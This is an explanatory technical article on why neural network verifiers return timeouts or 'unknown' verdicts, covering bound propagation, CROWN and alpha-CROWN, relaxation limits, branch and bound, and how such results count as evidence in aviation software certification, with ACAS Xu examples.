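# Timeouts and inconclusive verdicts from neural network verifiers as certification evidence

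## What a verifier reports and what certification asks of it

A neural network verifier is a program that tries to prove mathematically that a neural network behaves acceptably for every input in a stated region. The network is a function with thousands or millions of numerical parameters, which training adjusts until the outputs fit a set of examples. Nobody can check such a function by reading its parameters, so engineers usually test it on sample inputs. A proof covers every input in the region, including those the engineers never tried, which makes it attractive evidence where a wrong output could kill people and an authority has to approve the software before it is used.

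A verifier often stops without proving or disproving the property it is checking, because its approximation of the network is too coarse or the run reaches a time or memory limit. Civil aviation has well-established rules for judging software evidence, and an applicant (the company seeking approval for an aircraft or a piece of its equipment) needs to know how much an inconclusive run counts as evidence under those rules.

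### A property and its verdicts

A much-used example is ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It advises an aircraft, the "ownship", how to turn when another aircraft, the "intruder", comes near. Its logic was originally stored in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about fitting it in the memory of certified avionics hardware. Researchers therefore trained 45 small neural networks, less than 3 megabytes in total, as a possible substitute. Each network takes five numbers (the distance to the intruder, two angles and the two aircraft's speeds) and returns a score for each of five possible advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The advisory with the lowest score is the best one.

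*Reluplex* (2017), which introduced a verifier of the same name, sets out ten properties for these networks. One requires that "clear of conflict" not have the lowest score when an intruder is directly ahead and closing. It applies when the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within 0.06 radians (about three and a half degrees) of straight ahead, and flying almost exactly towards the ownship. The ownship's speed is at least 980 feet per second and the intruder's at least 960, so the two would close the horizontal gap in under a second.

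A property consists of a network, a region of inputs and a condition on the outputs. Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT*, write it as N(X) ⊆ Y, where X is the region, N(X) is the set of all outputs that the network N produces from it, and Y is the set of acceptable outputs. A requirement is a statement in the applicant's certification data that the network must meet, such as "the system shall not advise clear of conflict when a close intruder is approaching head-on". Covering one requirement usually takes many properties. The head-on requirement took 42, because the researchers checked it on 42 of the 45 networks.

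The input region is harder to specify for images because no formula defines the set of pictures that contain a pedestrian. Developers settle for local robustness, which means checking whether every image within a small distance of a sample image gets the same label. Each sample image gives a separate property to verify.

Once the verifier starts on a property, the run can end in any of seven ways.

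| Ending | What happened | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Proved | The verifier showed that the condition holds over the whole region | Decisive |
| Violated | The verifier found a concrete input in the region that breaks the condition | Decisive |
| Unknown | The analysis finished, but its bounds on the outputs were too loose to decide | Undecided |
| Timeout | The run reached its time limit | Undecided |
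| Out of memory | The run used up the machine's memory | Undecided |
| Unsupported operator | The network or the property contains an element that the tool cannot process | Undecided |
| Crash | A fault in the tool or its environment ended the run | Undecided |

Verdicts often appear under other names in tool logs. Many verifiers read their properties in VNN-LIB, a common query language that *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) formalises. In VNN-COMP, the field's annual contest, a query describes a violation of the property, so "unsat" (no input produces the violation) means proved and "sat" means violated.

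The contest makes the same distinction between decisive and undecided endings. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), gives ten points for a correct "proved" or "violated" and none for a timeout, a runtime error or an "unknown". The five undecided endings are worth the same as evidence about the network, but they differ in what an engineer can do next. A longer run may resolve a timeout but never an unsupported operator, and a log that records both as "inconclusive" loses that difference. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports both kinds of ending. With a limit of 900 seconds, more than half of the inconclusive verdicts came close to the limit, but almost a third came within the first seconds, because many of the verifiers rejected the problem.

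The ACAS Xu results include several of these outcomes. *Reluplex* proved the head-on property for all 42 networks in just under eight hours in total. For a distant and much slower intruder, the score for "clear of conflict" should stay below a fixed threshold. The tool proved this for 41 networks and timed out on the other four. A related property, that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-scored advice in the same situation, failed on 35 of 36 networks. This turned out to be acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice. Even a decisive verdict can therefore need an engineer's judgement, because the fault may lie in the property. The tool also timed out on a property with a far larger region, covering every angle and all distances up to 60,760 feet.

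### Sound, complete and incomplete

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given unlimited time and memory, it decides every property it supports. An incomplete verifier may return "unknown" no matter how long it is allowed to run.

Soundness is independent of the other two. The *Reluplex* calculus, the set of reasoning rules behind the tool, is both sound and complete because it can split the problem into finitely many cases, each simple enough to settle. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research organisation CEA, over-approximates N(X) with a set that contains every real output and usually some impossible ones. If that set fits inside Y, the property holds. If it does not, the excess may contain only impossible outputs, so the result is "unknown". A single pass of this kind is therefore sound but incomplete.

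A verifier can also be complete but unsound. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the example of a program that searches for a violating input and returns "true" whenever it finds none. The program is complete because it returns "true" for every true property. But it also returns "true" for a false property if the search misses the violating input. It never returns "unknown", and its "true" is no stronger evidence than a passed test. A tool can also be neither sound nor complete. PyRAT has a mode that accounts for rounding errors in its own arithmetic, which users can switch off for speed. Its proofs then no longer carry the same guarantee, and a single pass still returns "unknown" for some true properties.

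A complete verifier can still time out in practice, as *Reluplex* did. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) cites a comparison of several verification methods on collision avoidance that found no tool that was both complete and scalable. An applicant therefore cannot expect to avoid undecided properties by choosing a better verifier.

A proof that a verifier's rules are sound may not carry over to the program that applies them. The rules in *Reluplex* are sound, but the program uses floating-point numbers, which computers round at every step. It checks the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and restores its working data when the error exceeds one millionth. *Reluplex* acknowledges that these measures raise confidence in the results but do not guarantee soundness.

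Verifiers generally reason about exact real-number arithmetic, but the network in the aircraft computes with finite precision, where the order of operations can change the result. In double precision, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ evaluated from left to right gives 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. A network's outputs can therefore depend on the hardware and software that run it. Szász and colleagues built networks that detect the order or precision of the operations and change their behaviour accordingly, and these networks misled every verifier tested. An applicant who trains its own network is unlikely to build in this behaviour deliberately. Even so, "sound" in a tool's documentation usually describes a guarantee about the mathematical network, and somebody has to argue separately that it holds for the deployed one.

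### Credit, qualification and the tool operational requirements

Certification is a regulatory authority's legal recognition that a product complies with its requirements. For airborne software the main reference is DO-178C, issued jointly by the standards bodies RTCA and EUROCAE in 2011. It covers the whole software life cycle, from planning through development and verification to quality assurance, and sets objectives that the applicant must achieve without prescribing the method. The number of objectives depends on the software level, which runs from E (a fault has no effect on safety) to A (a fault can cause the loss of the aircraft). Cofer (2015), in *Are You Qualified For This Position?*, counts 71 objectives at level A. *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), an advisory circular from the US aviation authority, the FAA, describes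 DO-178C as one acceptable route to approval but not the only one. An applicant who takes that route should satisfy every objective for the software's level. The European counterpart, EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, contains the same instruction.

Certification credit is an authority's acceptance that evidence satisfies a required objective, in full or in part. Cofer's example is the mode logic of a flight guidance system, the part that decides which autopilot mode is active. Engineers at Rockwell Collins used a model checker, a tool that explores all the states a design can reach, to show among other things that exactly one mode is active at any time. That result counted towards the objective that detailed software requirements comply with the higher-level ones. A proof that supports no objective therefore earns no credit.

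DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, governs the use of formal methods to earn such credit. Formal methods are mathematical models together with analyses of them, and DO-333 admits only sound analyses. The reason to use them is a limit of testing that DO-178C acknowledges in a line quoted in AbsInt's *Relation to safety standards*: "Testing, in general, cannot show the absence of errors". Under DO-333, formal analysis may replace some tests. Pothon and Ochem (2025), in *AdaCore Technologies for Airborne Software*, consider almost all verification objectives potential candidates, apart from the tests that show the software is compatible with its target computer, but note that aviation has limited experience with such replacement so far. Experience with neural networks is even more limited. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, the page for a joint study with Collins Aerospace from April 2023, reports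 that formal methods can serve a set of key objectives in the agency's guidance for machine learning, and lists the scalability of the tools among the open problems.

To qualify a tool, an applicant shows that it is dependable enough for its results to earn certification credit. This is required when the tool automates, reduces or eliminates a step in the certification process and nobody checks its output. DO-330 governs the process, which has five levels, from TQL-1, for tools that could insert an error into the most critical software, down to TQL-5, for tools that could only fail to detect one. A verifier that only automates a verification step needs TQL-5. If the applicant also relies on its verdicts to reduce some other activity, the verifier needs TQL-4 for software at levels A and B. TQL-4 is much more demanding, because at that level and above the tool's own development has to meet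 much the same objectives as airborne software. Qualification also holds only for one project and one stated credit, so a vendor can sell a "qualifiable" tool but not a qualified one. NASA's *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330* describes a trial qualification of a model checker that Rockwell Collins carried out between 2014 and 2016, when formal methods tools had rarely been through the process.

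The applicant qualifies the tool against the tool operational requirements (TOR), which set out, from the user's perspective, what the tool must do in its intended use. At TQL-5, the expected evidence is a set of test cases that demonstrate compliance with the TOR, so any behaviour the TOR omit may never be tested. For a verifier, that could include everything it does when it fails to reach a verdict.

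### Wrong proofs and missing ones

Suppose the head-on property is false for one of the ACAS Xu networks, and the network advises "clear of conflict" for an intruder at 1,600 feet. If a verifier wrongly reports "proved", the defect stays in the network, and the applicant, who appears to have conclusive evidence, drops the tests that might have exposed it. If the verifier reports "unknown", the defect is still there, but the record shows an open question and the applicant has no grounds for dropping any tests. The applicant still needs evidence to meet the objective, because an "unknown" supplies none.

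A wrong "violated" is far less dangerous than a wrong "proved", because the verifier has to supply the offending input and anyone can run the network on it. No equally quick check exists for a claim about infinitely many inputs. When two tools disagree in VNN-COMP, the burden of proof therefore falls on the one that reports a violation, and the organisers evaluate its input themselves. The contest's penalties reflect the danger of wrong results. A wrong result loses 150 points, enough to cancel fifteen correct answers, while an "unknown" carries no penalty. The organisers chose that ratio for a contest, and it is not a safety argument, but tool qualification ranks the errors in the same order. It guards against a verification tool failing to detect an error, which is what happens when the tool wrongly reports "proved".

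An "unknown" is harmless only while readers can see it. The summary "no violations found in 45 runs" could describe 45 proofs, or the 41 proofs and four timeouts that *Reluplex* reports for the distant, slower intruder. A reader who mistakes the second case for the first counts four undecided results as proofs, even though the verifier made no mistake. Any of those four networks could be used in service, because the choice among the 45 depends on the previous advisory and the time left until the two aircraft lose vertical separation.

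An applicant who wants credit for a verifier's results therefore has to settle how the tool must report undecided results so that nobody can mistake one for a proof. The applicant also has to settle what it may claim about a requirement when some of the properties that cover it remain undecided.

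## Why bound propagation leaves true properties undecided

A property that a verifier reports as "unknown" is often true. Most fast verifiers use bound propagation, which starts from the limits on the inputs and computes guaranteed limits on the values in each successive layer until it reaches the outputs. Each step may add values that cannot occur, and these accumulate.

Verifiers approximate because an exact answer takes a lot of computation. A neuron computes z, a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and applies an activation function to it. The most common activation function, ReLU, returns z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Each ReLU therefore has two cases, and a network with 300 of them, such as an ACAS Xu network, has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations. Bound propagation avoids checking every combination by replacing each neuron with a simpler approximation that covers both cases.

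### Interval propagation

The simplest form of bound propagation keeps a lower and an upper limit for each neuron. Suppose a neuron computes z = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b, and each xᵢ lies between lᵢ and uᵢ. Then z is largest when xᵢ equals uᵢ wherever the weight wᵢ is positive and lᵢ wherever it is negative, and smallest when these choices are reversed. If z lies in [l, u], then ReLU(z) lies in [max(l, 0), max(u, 0)]. The calculation takes little more computation than running the network twice.

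Bound propagation can leave a true property undecided even for a very small network. Consider a network with an input x in [−1, 1], two hidden units h₁ and h₂ that both compute ReLU(x), and an output y = h₁ − h₂. The two units always have the same value, so y is 0 for every input. The property to check is "y is at most 0.25", which is true by a margin of 0.25.

Interval propagation bounds both h₁ and h₂ to [0, 1]. The largest possible difference within those bounds is 1 − 0 = 1, so the upper bound on y is 1 and the verdict is "unknown". No input can produce both h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 0, but interval propagation does not rule this out because it ignores that both units depend on the same x.

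Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) acknowledge in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* that interval bounds can be quite loose for general networks. They obtain tight bounds by accounting for the verifier when training the network.

### Linear bounds: CROWN and alpha-CROWN

Linear bound propagation replaces the two numbers with two linear functions of the input, so some of the dependence on x survives. CROWN, which Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, introduced, is the best-known method of this kind. It distinguishes three cases for a ReLU whose input z lies in [l, u]:

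- If l ≥ 0, the neuron is always active and ReLU(z) = z.
- If u ≤ 0, the neuron is always inactive and ReLU(z) = 0.
- If l < 0 < u, the neuron is unstable, because it is active for some inputs and inactive for others.

The first two cases are already linear and need no approximation. In the third, CROWN encloses the ReLU between two straight lines:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), with α anywhere between 0 and 1.

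The upper line connects the ReLU's endpoints on the interval, (l, 0) and (u, u). The lower line passes through the origin with slope α and stays at or below the ReLU for any α from 0 to 1.

CROWN works backwards from the output. It writes the output as a weighted sum of the neurons in the last hidden layer. To get an upper limit, it substitutes the upper line for each unstable neuron with a positive weight and the lower line for each one with a negative weight. The result is a weighted sum of values one layer earlier, and the method repeats the substitution until only the inputs remain:

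y ≤ a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ + c.

Over a box in which each input can move by ε either side of a centre point, the largest value of this expression is its value at the centre plus ε(|a₁| + … + |aₙ|). Drawing the lines requires l and u for every hidden neuron, so CROWN first bounds each of those neurons in the same way, as if it were an output. For m layers of n neurons, the total work grows as m²n³. Zhang and colleagues computed such a bound for a network of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core.

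In the two-unit example, l = −1 and u = 1, so the upper line is (x + 1)/2 and the lower line is αx. The output is h₁ − h₂, so h₁ takes the upper line and h₂ the lower one:

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 − αx = 0.5 + (0.5 − α)x.

Over [−1, 1] the largest value of the right-hand side is 0.5 + |0.5 − α|.

| α | Upper bound on y as a function of x | Largest value on [−1, 1] |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 + 0.5x | 1, at x = 1 |
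| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5, at every x |
| 1 | 0.5 − 0.5x | 1, at x = −1 |

Even the best choice of α leaves the limit at 0.5, twice the threshold of 0.25, and the true property stays undecided.

The choice of α still matters. CROWN's standard rule sets α to 1 when u is at least as large as |l| and to 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the lower line and the ReLU. Here it gives α = 1 and a limit of 1, no better than intervals. Fast-Lin, an earlier method, always makes the lower line parallel to the upper one, which here gives α = 0.5 and a better limit of 0.5. CROWN did better in tests on image classifiers, where Zhang and colleagues report certified limits up to 26% better than Fast-Lin's. CROWN's rule sets α for each neuron separately, but the best slope for a neuron depends on how its error combines with the errors of others in the property under test.

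Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, therefore let an optimiser choose the slopes. Their method, now known as alpha-CROWN, computes how the final bound changes with each α and adjusts all of them step by step on a graphics processor. Every α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so stopping the optimiser early can make the bound looser but not unsound. On the two-unit example, the best bound it can reach is 0.5. Ladner and colleagues list the method among the core techniques of α,β-CROWN, which won VNN-COMP in 2026.

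Splitting the region at x = 0 lets bound propagation prove the property. On [−1, 0] both units are inactive and y = 0. On [0, 1] both are active and y = x − x = 0. The linear bounds are exact on each half, so the property holds on the whole region. Branch and bound is based on repeated splitting of this kind.

The same split helps interval bounds much less. On [0, 1], they still give both units the range [0, 1] and return a limit of 1. Proving the property with interval bounds requires cutting [0, 1] into pieces no wider than 0.25, for a total of five pieces, compared with two for linear bounds. The amount of splitting needed to prove a property therefore depends on the bounding method as well as the network.

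### Where the looseness comes from

The fault in the two-unit example, losing track of how neurons depend on each other, also affects linear bounds, though less severely. *When to Trust AI*, by Kwiatkowska and Zhang, works through a network with two inputs, each in [−1, 1]. The network's first layer computes z₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and z₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and a neuron in the next layer computes ReLU(z₁ + 3z₂). Intervals allow z₁ and z₂ to both reach 2 at once, which gives an upper limit of 2 + 6 = 8. Linear bounds account for x₂ raising one sum while lowering the other, which reduces the limit to 7. The true maximum is 6, at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1. The linear limit is still too high because each ReLU has its own pair of lines, and the calculation lets every neuron take its worst-case line at once.

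Loose bounds leave a true property undecided only when they cross its threshold. The property in that example is that the first output is never smaller than the second. Linear bounds put the second output between −17.4 and 0, although it never falls below −16. The proof still succeeds because it uses only the upper bound, which is exact. The same bounds would leave undecided another true property, that the first output is at most 6.5.

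For an unstable neuron with limits [l, u], the upper line lies furthest above the ReLU at z = 0, where the gap is u|l|/(u + |l|). The gap is 0.5 for limits of [−1, 1] and about 0.09 for [−0.1, 1]. A stable neuron has no gap. If every neuron is stable throughout the region, the network is linear there and linear bounds are exact.

A larger input region widens each neuron's limits, which increases the gap, and makes more neurons unstable. In the two-unit example with x in [−ε, ε], the best linear bound on y is ε/2, which proves the property only for ε up to 0.5. CROWN's standard rule gives a bound of ε, which proves it only up to 0.25. The output is 0 in all of these cases, so the property holds even where the bounds fail to prove it.

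Bounds get looser with depth because the bounds on later neurons are computed from approximations of earlier ones. Suppose the two-unit network continues with a third unit that computes ReLU(y − 0.25). Since y is always 0, this unit's input is always −0.25 and it never activates. But the best linear bounds place y between −0.5 and 0.5, so they place the unit's input between −0.75 and 0.25. The verifier has to treat the unit as unstable and allow it an output of up to 0.25. If the next layer multiplies that output by 10, the error becomes 2.5.

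Because of the same chain of dependence, when alpha-CROWN adjusts the slopes in early layers, it also tightens the limits l and u of later neurons, which tightens their lines. Xu and colleagues show that this can produce better bounds than a linear programming solver, which finds the best answer under linear constraints but has to take l and u as fixed. This doesn't help in the two-unit example, because −1 and 1 are already the exact limits on x.

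### The convex relaxation barrier

Choosing better lines can tighten the bound only so far. A linear programming solver can use both extreme lower lines at once, ReLU(z) ≥ 0 and ReLU(z) ≥ z, together with the upper line. These three lines form a triangle, the smallest convex set containing the ReLU's graph between l and u, so no convex description of one ReLU in terms of its own input z can be tighter. (A set is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points.) The triangle still gives 0.5 for the two-unit network, because at x = 0 it permits h₁ = 0.5 and h₂ = 0. This agrees with a general result, cited by Xu and colleagues, that for fixed limits l and u the best possible slopes give the same bound as the linear program.

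In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) showed that a large family of methods, including CROWN and Fast-Lin, all solve versions of one relaxed problem and cannot beat its optimum. They proved that the same limit applies to a second family, which works with the problem's mathematical dual. To find out how much verifiers would gain by reaching this optimum, they spent more than 22 CPU-years computing it for networks that classify handwritten digits and small photographs.

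Salman and colleagues estimated, for each image, the largest distance within which no change to the image alters the label. Relaxed methods give a lower bound on this distance by proving that smaller changes are safe, and a search for misclassified images gives an upper bound. The optimal relaxation raised the lower bound only slightly, and the upper bound remained 1.5 to 5 times larger. At any distance between the two bounds, local robustness is undecided, since the relaxation cannot prove it and the search has not refuted it. Some of that gap could exist because the search missed violations. But the researchers also compared the share of images that each method certified with exact answers where they had them, and the optimal relaxation did not close that gap significantly either.

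An applicant cannot always avoid the problem by choosing a network that suits the verifier. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (2021) proves that for some datasets of only three points on a line, no ReLU network exists whose classification interval arithmetic can completely prove. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) finds no fundamental limit for relaxations in general when the function has a single variable, but it does find one for functions of two variables, even the function that picks the larger of two numbers.

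Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, calculate the bound for a network that computes max(x₁, x₂) as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with both inputs in [0, 1]. The ReLU's input z = x₁ − x₂ lies in [−1, 1], so the relaxation's upper line is (z + 1)/2. Replacing the ReLU with this line gives x₂ + (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 = (x₁ + x₂ + 1)/2, which has a maximum of 1.5, but the true maximum is 1. No relaxation that treats each ReLU separately, using only its own input, can exactly bound any ReLU network that computes this function.

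One way past this barrier is to relate each ReLU to all the separate values that make up its input sum z, as well as to z itself. Tjandraatmadja and Anderson (2020) do this in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* and verify significantly more properties for a modest increase in computation. In the example, ReLU(x₁ − x₂) cannot exceed 1 − x₂, so adding x₂ gives the exact limit of 1. The two-unit network does not benefit, because each of its units has only one input. It needs a multi-neuron relaxation, which describes several neurons jointly and can include the constraint h₁ = h₂. The bound on y then drops to 0 without splitting.

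Multi-neuron relaxations can also leave true properties undecided. Mao and colleagues construct a network with two inputs in [−1, 1] whose first layers produce a pair of values (u₁, u₂). The pairs (2, 0) and (0, 2) occur, but their midpoint, (1, 1), does not. The remaining layers compute |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, which is at least 1 for every pair that occurs and 0 at (1, 1). A convex set that contains (2, 0) and (0, 2) must also contain (1, 1). Any relaxation that handles one layer at a time therefore returns a lower bound of 0 or less, however many neurons it treats jointly, and cannot prove the true property that the output is at least 0.5. Scaling up the output weights makes the error arbitrarily large.

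Handling several layers together does not remove the problem. Mao and colleagues prove that for any fixed fraction of the layers short of the whole network, there is a network on which the relaxation fails, again by an arbitrarily large margin. They construct this network by inserting extra layers that pass values through unchanged, which separates the two parts the relaxation would need to handle together. The result extends to common smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid, and they have formalised all their proofs in the proof checker Lean.

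These theorems establish that every relaxation leaves some true property undecided on some network, so a vendor cannot correctly claim that a single pass of convex relaxation will decide every true property. Only running the verifier can show how often this happens on an applicant's own network. To be complete, a tool has to combine the relaxation with another method, usually splitting.

### Approximate and exact methods on ACAS Xu

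*NNV* (Tran, Yang and colleagues, 2020) reports an early comparison that measured the difference by running several methods on all 45 ACAS Xu networks for two properties. The first was the head-on property, and the second was the same requirement for a slower intruder that is straight ahead and flying away.

The exact method tracks the set of reachable values through the network and splits it wherever a ReLU's input could be either positive or negative. The three approximate methods never split the set. A zonotope describes it as a centre plus a weighted sum of variables that each range freely over [−1, 1], and a star set adds linear constraints among those variables. The abstract domain method belongs to the same family as CROWN.

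| Method | Head-on: proved / violated / unknown | Time (s) | Flying away: proved / violated / unknown | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact star sets | 42 / 3 / 0 | 1,371 | 42 / 3 / 0 | 470 |
| Approximate star sets | 29 / 0 / 16 | 52 | 32 / 0 / 13 | 19 |
| Abstract domain | 19 / 0 / 26 | 72 | 0 / 0 / 45 | 7 |
| Zonotope | 2 / 0 / 43 | 3 | 1 / 0 / 44 | 5 |

The paper's text and detailed results give 19 proofs for the abstract domain method on the head-on property, but its summary table gives 10. The paper also explains its verdict labels the wrong way round, with "SAT" for safe and "UNSAT" for unsafe. A reader who relied on that explanation would conclude that 42 of the 45 networks violate the head-on property, when in fact 42 satisfy it.

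The approximate star method was about 25 times faster than the exact one and left 29 of the 90 properties undecided. The exact method proved 23 of those 29. On the first network, for example, the approximate method returned "unknown" on the head-on property after 1.9 seconds, and the exact method proved it in 399 seconds. *Reluplex* took 6,156 seconds to prove the same property.

The other six undecided properties were false. They concern the three networks that the original *Reluplex* study left out when it checked the head-on property. *Reluplex* found a violating input for each of the six within three seconds, so the violations were easy to find by searching for them. The comparison is dated, since leading tools such as α,β-CROWN now combine fast bounds with splitting in a single run. The approximate step in these tools can still return "unknown" for both true and false properties.

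### What an "unknown" tells an applicant

An "unknown" means that one method, with one set of settings, found no proof. The numbers behind it don't justify a stronger conclusion. If the property requires an output of at most 0.25, an upper bound of 0.26 from the verifier doesn't mean that the property is almost proved, and an upper bound of 5 isn't a warning that the property is false.

A verifier's bound can miss the threshold by less for a false property than for a true one. For the single-input network y = x on [−1, 1], the property "y is at most 0.99" is false, yet the verifier's upper bound of 1 is only 0.01 above the threshold. CROWN's standard rule misses the threshold by 0.75 in the two-unit example, where the property is true. The size of the gap also depends on the units of the output. Multiplying the output weights and the threshold by 100 turns a gap of 0.25 into one of 25 without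 changing whether the property holds.

The gap is therefore not a probability that the property is false. It is also not the share of inputs that violate the property, because the calculation never measures how many inputs lead to which output. A fixed network either satisfies a fixed property or does not, so a probability would have to come from another source, such as a record of how similar cases turned out. Even such a record depends on the tool. In the comparison by Tran and colleagues, the same six false properties make up about a fifth of the approximate star method's 29 unknowns, but only about a fifteenth of the zonotope method's 87. A less precise verifier makes an "unknown" look more reassuring because it leaves more true properties unproved.

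If a sound verifier leaves "y is at most 0.25" undecided but computes an upper bound of 0.5, it has still proved that y is at most 0.5. Engineers who can show that the aircraft tolerates an output of 0.5 can restate the property with that threshold and use the existing proof. If the threshold has to stay at 0.25, they need a tighter relaxation or a finer split of the region, and both take more computing time.

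## How time and memory limits leave properties undecided

A verifier that keeps splitting the input region gets tighter bounds on each part, so it can decide properties that a single pass of bound propagation leaves as "unknown". Most leading verifiers are based on this procedure, called branch and bound. But the number of parts can grow exponentially, and many runs reach their time or memory limit before the verifier has checked every part.

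### Branch and bound step by step

The verifier first bounds the output over the whole region. If that does not settle the property, it puts the region in a queue and repeats four steps:

1. Take an undecided part from the queue.
2. Split it in two, either by halving the range of one input or by picking an unstable neuron and treating its active and inactive cases separately.
3. Bound the output over each of the two new parts.
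4. Discard any part on which the bounds prove the condition, and return the others to the queue.

The property is proved once the queue is empty. If the verifier finds a concrete input that breaks the condition, it stops and reports a violation. Most tools run a quick search for such an input at the start, and some also search each new part. If the run reaches its time or memory limit before either outcome, the property stays undecided.

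In the earlier two-unit network, h₁ and h₂ both compute ReLU(x) and the output is y = h₁ − h₂. The property is still "y is at most 0.25", but x now lies in [−1, 2]. On a subinterval [l, u] with 0 strictly inside it, the best linear upper bound on y is u|l|/(u + |l|). On any other subinterval, both units are stable and the bound is 0.

| Step | Part | Upper bound on y | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [−1, 2] | 0.67 | Undecided, split at 0.5 |
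| 2 | [0.5, 2] | 0 | Proved |
| 3 | [−1, 0.5] | 0.33 | Undecided, split at −0.25 |
| 4 | [−1, −0.25] | 0 | Proved |
| 5 | [−0.25, 0.5] | 0.17 | Proved |

Splitting on a neuron takes three bounds instead of five. If h₁ is inactive, y = −h₂, which is never above 0. If h₁ is active, y = x − h₂, which is also never above 0 because h₂ is at least x.

Input splitting suits networks with few inputs, such as the ACAS Xu networks, which have five. For an image of 28 by 28 pixels, halving the range of every pixel once would produce 2⁷⁸⁴ parts.

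### The worst case

Each neuron split settles at least one unstable neuron, so a network with k unstable neurons allows at most k splits in a row and at most 2ᵏ parts at the end. Kaulen, König and Hoos (2025) explain in *Dynamic Algorithm Termination for Branch-and-Bound-based Neural Network Verification* that this makes the method complete for ReLU networks, because once the verifier has split every unstable neuron, only linear problems remain, which a linear programming solver can solve exactly.

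Twenty unstable neurons give about a million parts, and fifty give about 10¹⁵. A verifier that bounded a million parts per second would need 36 years for fifty neurons. Most runs stay far below the worst case, because once the verifier proves a part, it doesn't have to split that part further.

Input splitting has no such limit. The two-unit network also satisfies the stricter property "y is at most 0", but repeated halving of [−1, 2] never puts a cut at 0, so one part always extends to both sides of 0. The upper bound on y for that part is always slightly positive, so the verifier could keep splitting it forever.

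Davis, Sha and colleagues (2026) rule out this endless loop for VERAPAK, a verifier that splits the input space into parts, in *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine*. They give each part a budget of remaining splits, based on the smallest gap between two 32-bit floating-point numbers, 2⁻¹⁴⁹. An input range of width 1 then allows 149 successive halvings, and five such inputs allow 745. They use the proof tool Dafny to show that the loop always ends, even if every call to the underlying verifier returns "unknown". But a run that used the full budget for five inputs could produce up to 2⁷⁴⁵ parts, so in practice it would reach the time limit first.

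A better splitting rule is unlikely to remove the worst case. *Reluplex* proves that deciding whether a ReLU network has a violating input is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast on every network. The proof turns another NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses, each with three terms such as "a is true" or "b is false", and the task is to find variable values that make at least one term in every clause correct.

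The network has one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. For a clause whose terms have the values p, q and r, it computes

1 − ReLU(1 − p − q − r),

which is 1 if at least one term is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. The sum over n clauses reaches n only when the inputs satisfy all of them. Additional ReLUs prevent fractional inputs from reaching the same total. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether the sum can reach n would therefore solve every 3-SAT problem quickly. Restricting the network's width does not help: *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) gives a similar reduction for narrow networks, which packs the values of all the variables into the digits of a single input.

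Proofs can also be long. A single input can prove a violation, but *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024) shows that establishing robustness is co-NP-complete. Unless a widely held conjecture is wrong, some true properties of this kind have no short proof.

### Complete verifiers under a limit

These worst-case results mean that a complete verifier with a time limit is incomplete in practice. They do not predict how long a verifier will take on a particular network.

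Raising the time limit may help little. If the verifier resolves none of the parts, their number doubles with each level of splitting, so doubling the time allows only one more split per part. *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (2021) notes that each split also improves the bounds less as the search goes deeper.

The verifier can run out of memory before it runs out of time. Splitting a part of the region removes one entry from the queue and may add two, so the queue grows whenever the verifier can prove neither of the new parts. Working on the newest part first keeps the queue short but can keep the search in one difficult area of the region.

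Complete verifiers also differ in which properties they finish. König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, ran five of them on 2,500 local robustness properties of ReLU networks that classify handwritten digits. Of these properties, 1,913 were decided by at least one tool, but only 42 were decided by all five. Whether a property is left undecided therefore depends heavily on the tool, its settings and its resource limit, as well as on the network.

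Published limits vary widely. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) allowed most runs two hours and 20 gigabytes of memory on one processor core. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) allowed 45 seconds of branch and bound, recorded the runs that exceeded that limit as "unknown", and left them out of its robustness statistics.

### What a stopped run still holds

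Suppose the time limit ends the run on the two-unit network after step 3. The verifier has proved the property for every x in [0.5, 2], which is half of the region. The other half is undecided, with an upper bound of 0.33 on y. The largest bound on any part holds for the whole region, so the run has also proved that y never exceeds 0.33, down from the initial bound of 0.67. These results are as sound as a complete proof, but a log entry that reads only "timeout" omits them.

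After step 4, the verifier would have proved two of the three parts, and those two cover three quarters of the region. The share of parts proved, which Kaulen and colleagues use to track progress, therefore differs from the share of the region proved.

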